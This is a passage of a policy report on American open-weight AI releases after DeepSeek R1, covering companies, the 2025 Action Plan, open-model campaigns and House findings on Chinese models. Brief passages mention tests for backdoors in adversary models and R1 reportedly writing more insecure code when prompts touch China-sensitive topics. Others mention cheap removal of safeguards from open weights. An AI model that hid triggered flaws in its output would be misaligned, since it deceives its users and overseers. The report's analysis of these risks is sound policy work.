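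### Start-ups and non-profits

Reflection AI, a start-up founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, most directly credited Chinese competition. It raised $2 billion in October 2025, in a round that Nvidia led, and presented itself as an American answer to DeepSeek. Co-founder Misha Laskin told TechCrunch that DeepSeek and Qwen had been a wake-up call. Reflection planned to publish weights while keeping its training data and methods private, and to earn money from large companies and governments. Its first model was due in early 2026, so its contribution to openness in the year after R1 was only a plan.

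Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in February 2025, also promised an open-source component in its first product. That product, Tinker, came out in October 2025. It is a paid service that lets customers fine-tune other companies' open-weight models, initially those of Meta and Alibaba, and download the results. Thinking Machines published no language model of its own that year, and it didn't need one because Tinker's customers could use free models from elsewhere, including China.

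In January 2026 Arcee AI, a smaller company, released Trinity Large, a model with about 400 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 license. The two more famous companies had only promised such a release.

The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit that was already publishing its data and code before R1, released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025. Lambert, who helped to build it, called the family "truly open" in his announcement. It includes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, anyone can inspect its training text, and it is open-source by the definitions used here. The institute has no sales to lose and had already published a 32-billion-parameter model in March 2025, so R1 probably influenced its choice of a reasoning model more than its openness. A shortage of computing power limits its models much more than any wish to hold back, and a public grant it won in August 2025 was meant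 to ease that shortage.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model, before or after R1. It has released other software, including the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to other programs.

The pressures that worked on Meta and Google were weak on Anthropic, which had no community around its weights and little low-priced traffic to lose. According to Ars Technica, Anthropic has also asked the US government for help against large-scale distillation by competitors, as OpenAI has. A company that objects to others using its models' answers to copy them would be unlikely to release the weights.

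### The companies side by side

The last column of the table gives the time between the launch of a closed model and the release of an open one that roughly matches it. A shorter time means a company gives away something closer to what it currently sells.

| Company | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Closed model that the open one roughly matches | Time between those two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
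| Meta | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Muse Wonder (October 2026) | Muse Spark 1.2 (on sale by August 2026) | more than 2 months |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | o4-mini (April 2025) | under 4 months |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | latest Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | about a year |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 (from December 2025) | none | none | no delay |
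| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 32B (November 2025) | none | none | no delay |
| Reflection AI | none in the year after R1 | none | none | does not apply |
| Thinking Machines Lab | none in the year after R1 | none | none | does not apply |
| Anthropic | none | latest Claude | none | does not apply |

OpenAI's four-month delay makes it look more open than it is, because gpt-oss matched only a small closed model and has had no general-purpose successor. Meta's delay is more impressive, because Muse Spark 1.2 was its strongest model on the market until shortly before Meta released its weights. When the delay is only two to three months, customers who can wait have little reason to pay.

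Google lost far more customers to Chinese models than Anthropic did, but it became more open only in its licensing, which is evidence against lost customers being the main pressure. Meta, which had the most developers to lose, had responded most strongly by October 2026, after initially becoming less open. What a company sells seems to predict its openness better than how hard Chinese releases hit it. Nvidia and Meta make their money from other products and release the weights of large models. Google and OpenAI sell access to their models and release the weights of small ones, while Anthropic, which depends most on selling access, releases none. Within those limits, R1 and its successors affected which types of model companies released, when they released them and under what licences.

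After R1, more American companies released open-weight models, and the number of releases grew. OpenAI released open-weight language models for the first time in almost six years, Nvidia moved from adapting Llama to training its own family, and Arcee, a small company, published a model with 400 billion parameters. But developers did not become more open with their best models. In July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its best model, and presented it as competitive with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched two months earlier. Since Llama 4, no American company that also sells closed models has published the weights of its best one.

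## What did the 2025 AI Action Plan promise open models, and what followed?

On 23 July 2025 the US government formally encouraged companies to publish open models, in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Three of the president's advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios (science), David Sacks (AI) and Marco Rubio (national security). The section on open models is about a page long and contains five of the plan's 103 recommendations. The plan is not a law, and Congress did not vote on it.

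### The case for open models

The White House argued that start-ups can adapt open models without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and governments can use them with sensitive data that they can't send to an outside company, and academics often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The White House also saw "geostrategic value" in open models, because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It concluded that America needed "leading open models founded on American values".

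Most of this argument applies equally to Chinese models. An American start-up can fine-tune R1 under its MIT licence, and a hospital can run R1 without sending patient records to anyone. Only the geostrategic reason requires the model to be American. The other reasons support an American model mainly where a company won't use a Chinese one. Nathan Lambert, who had helped to write the Allen Institute for AI's comment on the plan, said in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that start-ups were mostly building on Alibaba's Qwen, while larger companies were more hesitant.

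The argument about research is also weaker than it seems, because open-weight models such as gpt-oss don't come with the training data that the White House said researchers often need.

The White House left the choice to publish "fundamentally up to the developer" and limited the government to creating "a supportive environment". Lambert took this to mean that the government could mostly stay out of the large companies' way. He thought that if those companies had commercial reasons to keep their models closed, America would need other organisations to build strong open ones.

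### The five recommended actions

| Action | Who was responsible | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the market for computing power | The standards agency NIST, the White House science office (OSTP) and the National Science Foundation's (NSF) research-resource pilot | No federal market |
| Give researchers more access to companies' computing, models and data | No agency named; NSF runs the pilot | More than 25 private partners |
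| Build a permanent operation for the research resource | No agency named; NSF runs the pilot | $35 million award in September 2026 |
| Publish a new national AI research strategy | OSTP | Apparently unpublished |
| Bring people together to promote open models among small and medium-sized firms | The Commerce Department's NTIA | No sign of a meeting |

The market for computing power was the most ambitious item. According to Lambert, a start-up that wants 1,000 AI chips often has to rent them for two or three years to get a low price. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, renting them for only three months would cost about $4.4 million, but a two-year contract would commit the start-up to $35 million. It could buy the three months at the current price in a spot market, or agree today on a price for chips it will need next year in a forward market.

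The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the plan's progress up to 27 August 2026, found that the government had created neither kind of market. That month, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to set up platforms for financing AI infrastructure. The platforms might increase the supply of computing power, but they wouldn't by themselves let a start-up buy a small block of it.

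A better market for short-term computing might not have produced many more open models. Lambert attributed the shortage of American ones largely to the lack of business value in releasing them. OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed even though they had plenty of chips. Cheaper short-term computing would help a university or a small company such as Arcee much more than it would help them.

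### The research resource

The government has done the most work on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics access to computing power, data and models contributed by companies and federal agencies. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024, under President Biden.

NSF promised the next phase of NAIRR in response to the plan, according to the American Institute of Physics. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited proposals for an operations centre on 2 September 2025, six weeks after the plan came out. A year later NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the operation with a partner in Texas and receive $35 million over five years. The plan probably sped this up, but Lambert thought the NAIRR work the plan recommended was already largely under way.

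In *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, the San Diego centre's announcement, Bruch (2026) describes the centre's tasks as running a national portal, coordinating the contributors, and training and supporting users. The award is $7 million a year, a little more than the cost DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run, and pays for an organisation to manage computing power that others supply.

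Bruch reports that the pilot had already connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years. This helps people study open models and build small ones. It does much less for anyone trying to train a rival to DeepSeek, because dividing a pool of chips among hundreds of teams leaves too few for each. Lambert made this objection on the day the plan came out.

NSF's later program for regional computing hubs might concentrate resources more. In August 2026, NSF announced $100 million for up to ten hubs, but the money is for coordination, training and teaching, and NSF expects states, universities, companies and donors to contribute towards the computers. NSF presented the hubs as a response to a July 2026 White House science report, so they are weak evidence that the Action Plan worked.

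NAIRR still had no permanent legal status in September 2026, though a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill to establish it, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

### The research strategy and small firms

OSTP began work on the research strategy before the Action Plan. In April 2025 it asked the public how to rewrite the Biden administration's 2023 version, according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. In June 2025, NITRD's page described the strategy as still to come, and OSTP does not appear to have published it since. The strategy could have settled whether federal money should go to building open models or only to AI research in general. The Action Plan asked for the strategy to prioritize "theoretical, computational,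 and experimental research", which could mean either.

Lambert had not expected the item on small and medium-sized firms, but he welcomed it because he thought companies would have a better business reason to release open models if more firms used them. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* notes that the job went to NTIA, which had run the Biden administration's consultation on open weights. NTIA does not seem to have held a meeting on the subject by late 2026. It held a public listening session in March 2026, but on AI in wireless networks (NTIA, 2026).

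Gateway customers moved to open models, mostly Chinese ones, without NTIA's help. The White House had asked NTIA to promote open models without specifying American ones, so the shift matched the literal request but did little for the administration's geostrategic aim.

Across the whole plan, the Wilson Center counted seven recommendations with a completed public output, 54 partly implemented, nine in progress and 33 that it could not verify from public evidence. It found that agencies did best when they only had to publish a document or announce a program. Open models also seem to have been a low priority. When Kratsios testified to the House Science Committee in January 2026, he reduced the plan to three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology.

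### What the plan left out

The White House attached no money to the open-model section. Lambert noted that the executive branch has limited ability to distribute funds on its own, though its statements influence the rest of government and private companies. The largest public contribution to an American open model in this period was outside the five actions: NSF agreed to give $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to an Allen Institute project to build open-source models for science. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for that hearing, calls the project "consistent with" the plan. NSF announced the project only weeks after the plan, so the agency had probably been considering it for some time.

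The White House also did not require companies to release model weights, even if they take federal money. Elsewhere in the plan, it proposed using money as leverage. It recommended restricting some AI funding for states whose AI rules it considered burdensome, and buying language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". It offered no similar advantage to companies that publish weights.

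Government purchasing was the obvious way to promote open models. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had argued in 2023 that requiring open source in federal contracts would spread the benefits of public spending. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) reported that the White House had not encouraged federal agencies to use open models. Whitney McNamara of Beacon Global Strategies, a consulting firm, defended the omission, telling FedScoop that proprietary software is often the right choice and that the plan was the wrong place to be prescriptive.

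The White House also did not name a capability level above which developers should keep their weights private. In 2024, NTIA had advised gathering evidence and being ready to limit access, but the plan's open-model section includes no similar advice. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss for dangerous abilities in summer 2025, it used its own threshold for deciding whether to block the release.

The plan gave publishers of open weights no lasting protection, because this administration or the next could change the policy. On 2 December 2026 the Business Software Alliance was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

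### Chinese models, security tests and exports

Several provisions outside the open-model section also affect open models. The White House asked CAISI to study leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. It separately asked CAISI to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, and to track what those systems can do and how widely Americans use them.

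In June 2025, before the plan was published, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute as CAISI and asked it to lead evaluations of American and adversary systems. The plan added the political tests. It did not recommend banning Chinese models, and Lambert thought an immediate attempt to ban Qwen or DeepSeek was unlikely. However, he worried that testing models for national values could become mixed up with the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

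By August 2026, CAISI had published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. This makes model evaluation one of the better-implemented parts of the plan. But the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the results when they buy software or protect critical infrastructure.

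The White House also asked CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It reasoned that because America was ahead, the dangers in American models were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have. This assumes some delay before adversaries have equivalent models. The White House did not connect this reasoning to open models, but if an American company publishes a frontier model's weights, there is no delay because an adversary can download the model itself.

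The plan asked the Commerce Department to help companies export packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries. Commerce had received 78 applications by late August 2026 but had not publicly named a package. At a 2025 meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers, Kratsios presented open models as a way for countries to keep control of their data and adapt AI to their own needs. Open weights could spread American AI faster than the packages, since nobody has to apply for them. They also make it easier for a country to use an American model without the rest of the package, because it can run the weights on another supplier's chips.

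### China's use of American models

Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected, because some in the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. Policymakers had criticised Meta after reports that Chinese researchers had used Llama to develop military applications. American start-ups' use of DeepSeek's model had also disturbed US officials.

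These two worries call for different policies. More American open models would give start-ups an alternative to DeepSeek, but they would also give Chinese researchers more to download. The White House addressed the worry about start-ups but not the one about Chinese researchers, even though the plan's section on diplomacy mentions "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment". An open licence such as Apache 2.0 allows such free-riding, and no developer can enforce a geographical limit on weights that anyone can copy.

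The administration could have argued that releasing American open-weight models added little marginal risk, since Chinese researchers already had strong ones from Chinese companies. That argument would apply much more easily to gpt-oss than to the weights of OpenAI's best closed model. The White House endorsed "leading" open models without saying how far ahead of Chinese ones they should be.

### How much R1 changed policy

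President Trump ordered an AI plan on 23 January 2025 as part of replacing Biden's AI policy, not because of R1. The order came three days after R1's release and four days before Nvidia's shares fell. The government asked for public comments on 6 February (NITRD, *Comments Received in Response to*, 2025) and received more than 10,000.

The federal government was also reluctant to restrict open weights before R1, as NTIA's 2024 advice shows. The rest of the Biden administration had been less enthusiastic about open models. According to Lambert, Biden's 2023 order on AI affected them mainly by applying its testing rules to those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Semafor reports that the administration's reputation for being unfriendly to open models led companies such as Meta to campaign publicly for them.

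Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, three weeks after R1, fits the administration's existing views just as well. The plan quotes a passage about regulation, which Vance said would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Supporters of open models often make a similar argument, that strict rules protect large closed companies. But Vance held this kind of view before DeepSeek was famous. As a senator in 2024, he publicly proposed open source as an answer to political bias in AI.

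DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in the consultation. In its submission of 13 March 2025, OpenAI warned that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrow, and compared the risk of building on DeepSeek's models to that of using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Eighteen days later OpenAI announced its own open-weight model. Meta argued in its submission that open models were essential to beating China, which was also a defence of its own Llama models. Both companies cited competition with China when asking for things they already wanted, including freedom to train on copyrighted material. Their submissions are therefore better evidence of what they expected to persuade the White House than of why it acted.

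The plan's text is ambiguous about whether Chinese competition motivated its support for open models. The open-model section mentions neither China nor DeepSeek, and its arguments about start-ups, sensitive data and research would have made sense in 2024. But its passage on global standards and American values only matters if another country's models might become the standard, and by July 2025 the obvious candidates were Qwen and DeepSeek. Lambert, who had talked privately with White House staff, wrote that this passage matched the whole motivation for his campaign, the American DeepSeek Project.

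R1 and the other Chinese releases probably changed the government's goal more than its rules. In 2024 NTIA had recommended monitoring open weights for danger without restricting them, and a year later the White House wanted America to lead in them. The clearest evidence against a large effect is that the administration then did little to pursue that goal. Most of its work under the plan's open-model section extended a Biden-era program for academics.

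## What have the calls for American open-model programs asked for, and what have they got?

In July 2025, a few weeks before the White House published its plan, Nathan Lambert called for an "American DeepSeek Project" to build strong open models. In early August he relaunched it as the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models). By the end of November 2026 a congressman, a think tank, a university-led coalition and two House committees had also made proposals, but none had yet led to a program that trains models. The largest public contribution to an American open model was still the $75 million NSF awarded to the Allen Institute for AI in August 2025.

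### The ATOM Project

Lambert's *Towards American Truly Open Models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects on 4 August 2025, argued that America had lost its lead in open models, in both performance and use, and would fall further behind. At the time, Chinese companies had made all ten of the top open models on Arena and the top three on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The download counts he later published with Brand support his claim about use.

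Lambert blamed the loss of America's lead in open models on a shortage of American laboratories more than on any one company's mistakes. By his count, at least five Chinese laboratories were publishing models that matched or beat the best American open model. America was relying on Meta, so it could lose its lead after a single disappointing release, such as Llama 4.

He mainly recommended that America keep at least one laboratory that trains open models on 10,000 or more of the best chips available. Elsewhere in the text he asked for "multiple clusters" of that size in several centres, so that the effort would survive one laboratory's failure. He opposed dividing the chips among many small projects, because none would have enough to train a leading model.

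Lambert wanted these models to be the best in the world within six to twelve months. The largest would have between 200 billion and more than 600 billion parameters, and smaller models would run on devices as small as a phone. Ideally the laboratories would also publish their training data, code and intermediate versions, making the models open-source rather than just open-weight.

OpenAI released gpt-oss the next day. It met only part of the request, because it came without its training data and even the larger model was well below Lambert's range.

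ATOM is a private campaign, though some reports have described it as a government program. Lambert called it "a community movement" and wrote that he was neither raising money nor starting an organisation. Supporters could sign on the project's website without committing to anything. Lambert hoped that companies, philanthropists and government agencies would share the cost, but did not say how they should divide it. He worked at the Allen Institute, an obvious candidate for such money, so he had a stake in the outcome.

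### What 10,000 chips cost

Lambert's text has no total price, but a rough one is easy to work out. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, renting 10,000 chips for a year would cost:

*10,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 = about $175 million*

Three such clusters would cost about $526 million a year, not including salaries for teams that Lambert put at fifty to a few hundred people.

Lambert described 10,000 chips as the point at which a team can train a large model and keep experimenting at the same time. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3, and the final training run took about 57 days. On 10,000 similar chips, a run of that size would take less than 12 days if the work divided perfectly, and the laboratory could use the rest of the year for experiments.

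NSF's $75 million would rent one such cluster for about five months. With Nvidia's $77 million, the Allen Institute has $152 million, enough for about ten months. Spread over five years, the full amount would rent about 1,700 chips at a time, but the institute can't spend all of it on chips. The award is large for academic research but much smaller than Lambert's minimum request.

Private investors have committed far more. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025, enough to rent Lambert's cluster for eleven years. Private companies have also built models of the size he wanted. Arcee's Trinity Large has about 400 billion parameters and Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion, though Meta released its model two months after Lambert's twelve-month deadline.

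The quality of American open models is still a problem. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, a November column for the national-security publication Lawfare, Uren (2026) wrote that the open-weight models from Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab were "just not as good as the Chinese ones".

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026. Its official purpose, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026), is to have the Secretary of Commerce support "the adoption and use of American open artificial intelligence models". The bill would therefore promote the use of models but leave building them to others.

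*Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) describes a plan for the Commerce Department to look for barriers to using American open models and work with companies and start-ups to remove them. The department would also assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including leaks of personal data, censorship, weak safeguards, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would then publish its findings and compare the foreign models with American ones on use, cost and performance.

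Evans's office mentions no new money and describes no risk assessment for American open models, although users can retrain those to remove their safeguards too. The department would publish warnings about one group of models while promoting their competitors, which makes its comparisons easier to dismiss. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* calls this a double standard. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has an interest in the matter, but the department would be harder to accuse of bias if it applied the same tests to both groups.

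To qualify for support, a model must come from American developers, and models from "covered nations" or companies they control don't qualify. But some American companies fine-tune Chinese models, and a definition based on who developed and published a model may leave it unclear whether the resulting models count as American.

The bill has made little progress. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade considered it with 11 other bills on 1 September (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade*, 2026) and approved it the same day (Dress and Whitford, *US House panel advances bills on AI, supply chains, corporate duty restrictions*, 2026). The full committee, the House, the Senate and the president would all still have to act, although Global Times wrote that "the US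 Congress" had advanced the bill. The full committee does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

Evans's bill also has to compete for time on the House floor. By 17 September, the House had not voted on any of 11 AI bills that its Science Committee had approved in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Their main backer hoped to combine them for a vote in December, but Evans's bill was not among the 11. In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, so Evans's bill will probably have to be reintroduced and win Democratic support.

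In September, the Open Forum for AI, a coalition of universities and non-profits led by Carnegie Mellon University, published a statement calling for more American open models. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) quotes the statement as asking for more "focus, investment, and collaboration" from industry, academia and government. The quoted text doesn't specify how much money is needed, who should build the models or how capable they should be. The Open Source Initiative, which led the policy work, supports open models because they lower costs and let users keep control.

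### Antitrust protection in return for open models

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a way to get more open models without a public program. Closed developers want to cooperate against security threats, including Chinese companies that distil their models, but antitrust law limits how far competitors can coordinate. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly cut off a suspicious customer, for example, the customer might accuse them of an illegal boycott. The companies are asking Congress for a safe harbor, a rule that would protect this kind of cooperation from antitrust claims.

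The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests requiring companies to release open models in return for the safe harbor. Any company that used it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute thinks American releases have failed to compete partly because they are voluntary and irregular, so developers can't plan around them. OpenAI's record fits this complaint, since gpt-oss still had no general-purpose successor fifteen months after its release.

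In terms of the earlier inequality, the safe harbor adds a benefit, *P*, that a company gets only if it publishes:

*G + P > S − R*

The hypothetical firm would have lost 30 by publishing its best model, so legal protection would have to be worth more than 30 to make publishing worthwhile. It would have published its older model even without protection, because doing so gained it 7. The offer therefore matters mainly for models between the two, which a company would rather keep selling but could accept giving away. A company can also decline the offer, and Anthropic, which would give up the most by publishing, might prefer to cooperate less.

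The developers already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. The less they fear an antitrust case over this kind of cooperation, the less they would concede in exchange for protection from one.

The institute acknowledges that the models would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. It argues that such models exist, though the range is narrow.

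The schedule would be hard to set. The institute cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best Chinese open models trail the closed frontier on hacking tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. If the gap in general ability is similar, an American company that published each model a year after its launch would be offering a weaker model than people could already download from China. It would have to publish within about four months to stay ahead. If the gap then fell to two months, the delay would have to fall too for the policy to keep working. Chinese developers would in effect set the American release dates, and independent evaluators would have less time for each model.

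### What the House committees found

The most detailed recent proposal comes from two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China. In April 2026 they opened a joint investigation of Chinese AI models, naming DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They began with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committee published *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) at the end of July. By then, the White House and Congress were also weighing proposals to ban or limit open-weight models, according to Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026).

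The committees published their joint report on 20 November. They had collected documents and written answers from Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash, received classified briefings, and consulted federal agencies, academics, cybersecurity executives and frontier AI developers. Those developers compete with the models under investigation, so they have an interest in the outcome. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the committees also examined whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

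Airbnb ran Alibaba's models in customer support. DoorDash had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere had built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

According to Uren, all three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and that the Chinese models were competitive on each. Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility", but that it could fully adapt open-weight ones. The committees concluded that no American open-weight model offered the price and performance that companies wanted.

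Cost was a major part of the Chinese models' appeal. The committees found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API, but the average difference on Vercel's gateway in August was about a quarter of that. The committees didn't estimate what companies spend when they run the models on their own machines.

On OpenRouter, open-weight models received 60% of American token requests in August, and most of those models were Chinese. The committees warned that such figures could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because they leave out companies that run the weights privately. They do leave out those companies, but they also leave out most use of closed models, so nobody has a good measure of total use.

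The committees also found that Chinese developers owed much of their progress to distilling American models, in some cases through fraudulent accounts, and that American data-labelling companies had helped supply their training data. They described open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They said that state investors and subsidised computing power help Chinese developers bear heavy losses, and that some developers have begun to make money from this dependence by requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate licences.

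The chairmen compared this to Huawei. In 2012 another House committee warned that Huawei's telephone equipment threatened American networks, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later paid for a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen think an AI model is harder to remove because a company can rename it and build it into other products. But they estimate that replacing a model can take "months of work", while replacing the network equipment took years. A customer on a gateway can often change models in an afternoon, though switching is harder for a company that has fine-tuned a Chinese model on its own data.

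Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor in August. It would benefit commercially if Cursor moved to Grok, whatever the risk, so Cursor's plan is weak evidence that American companies are becoming warier of Chinese models.

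The committees' security case is stronger for some risks than for others. The chairmen's foreword cites an American developer's report that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. It also cites a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. These risks come from attackers using open weights, and they exist whether or not Airbnb uses Qwen for customer support.

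The evidence that adopting a Chinese model endangers a company is weaker. Uren calls this part of the joint report "a bit handwavy", because the committees warn of dangers that ordinary tests might not detect, a warning that could apply to any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' output as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering. The Manhattan Institute, which also worries about Chinese models, acknowledges there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in one. But it cites tests in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe security flaws up to 50% more often when the prompt mentioned topics sensitive in China.

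### What the committees recommended

The committees made 12 recommendations. On the American side, the main one is a national open-weight initiative with four parts:

- public computing power for developers;
- shared facilities for evaluating models;
- "lawful access to American frontier models for training";
- federal purchases, to give the models a first large customer.

They also suggested a contest for building open-weight models, like the prize contests for self-driving cars that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in the 2000s.

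The item on training may matter most. Closed developers' terms generally forbid customers from using a model's output to build a competing model. The recommendation would let approved American developers do so legally. DeepSeek's smaller models did much better with R1 as a teacher than without it, which suggests the gains could be large. An American start-up that could train on the output of the best closed models might catch up with Chinese developers without spending what OpenAI spends.

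OpenAI and Anthropic would supply the teacher models, but they have been asking the government for protection against distillation. Uren joked that their lobbyists would be outraged. If the government compelled access, the companies would earn less from frontier models and have less reason to train them. If it paid for access, the payments could become the most expensive part of the program. The companies might also insist on limits on what the resulting models could do.

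The committees combined this support with limits on Chinese models. They recommended that the government:

- ban Chinese models from federal systems, where an order that became public in October already covered DeepSeek in civilian agencies;
- ban them from work on federal contracts;
- remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them.

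Other recommendations cover tracking which models companies use, sharing threat information and punishing illicit distillation. Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar also want to agree on lasting rules with allies. They did not propose a general ban on private use, so under these recommendations Airbnb could probably keep using Qwen for customer support.

If the bans came into force before a good American open model existed, federal contractors would have to buy closed models at a higher price or use weaker open ones. This would be worse for contractors, but it would create demand for an American alternative, which the committees want.

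Neither committee can create a program by publishing these recommendations. Garbarino and Moolenaar will also lose their chairmanships in January, when the Democrats take control. Limits on China can still attract support from both parties. Lau and colleagues report that the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill. There is no similar sign of support for spending public money on open models.

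### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who would build the models | Who would pay | How capable | Safety test before release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM Project | One or more dedicated American laboratories | Companies, philanthropists and government, in unstated shares | Among the world's best, with a range of sizes | None mentioned | Private campaign |
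| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | American developers, as now | No new money mentioned | No target | None mentioned for American models | Through subcommittee |
| Open Forum for AI | Industry, academia and government together | Not stated | No target | None mentioned | Public statement |
| Manhattan Institute | Closed developers that use the safe harbor | The developers | Better than Chinese open models | Yes, by independent evaluators | Think-tank proposal |
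| House committees' initiative | Approved American developers | The government, through computing power and purchases | Competitive with Chinese models on price and performance | Shared evaluation, with no stated pass mark | Recommendation |

### Subsidy and duplication

A public program would pay for models that foreigners could use for free. A Chinese laboratory could download an American open-source model on the day of its release, study the training data and improve its own next model. Lambert responds that the country that builds a popular model gains influence and research that builds on its work, even when it can't charge for them. Economists often justify public funding of basic science in a similar way, since its benefits spread too widely for any one company to collect.

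Lambert compared cheap Chinese models to the goods that China has sold abroad below cost, and the House committees made a similar claim about state support. Chinese subsidies may explain why the models exist, but they don't explain the low prices of American hosts, which can compete to sell access to DeepSeek's published models without any Chinese subsidy. An American model of equal quality that needed as little computation could probably match those prices without permanent support, so any subsidy would mainly have to cover training.

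Private companies are already doing some of the work these programs would do. Nvidia publishes models and much of its data, Meta has returned to open weights, and Reflection has money to spend. A free public model could take customers from Reflection or Arcee, which hope to sell services around their own models. The House initiative avoids some of this competition by helping private developers, whereas Lambert's request for dedicated laboratories might create new competitors for them.

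However, private releases leave gaps. The Manhattan Institute cites a count in which 81% of Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. American companies can also stop publishing at any time, as Meta did after Llama 4. A public program makes most sense for things companies have little reason to supply, such as regular releases with full training data. The ATOM Project asks for the training data, but the House committees don't ask for it in the outline of their initiative.

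### Paying for dangerous ability

The House committees warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars in computing costs, but the same is true of any open-weight model, including American ones. An American model good enough to replace Zhipu's for coding would probably also be good at hacking, since coding and hacking draw on many of the same skills. OpenAI's partial attempt to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of gpt-oss brought no easy gains, and removing hacking skills from a model that people want for programming looks even harder.

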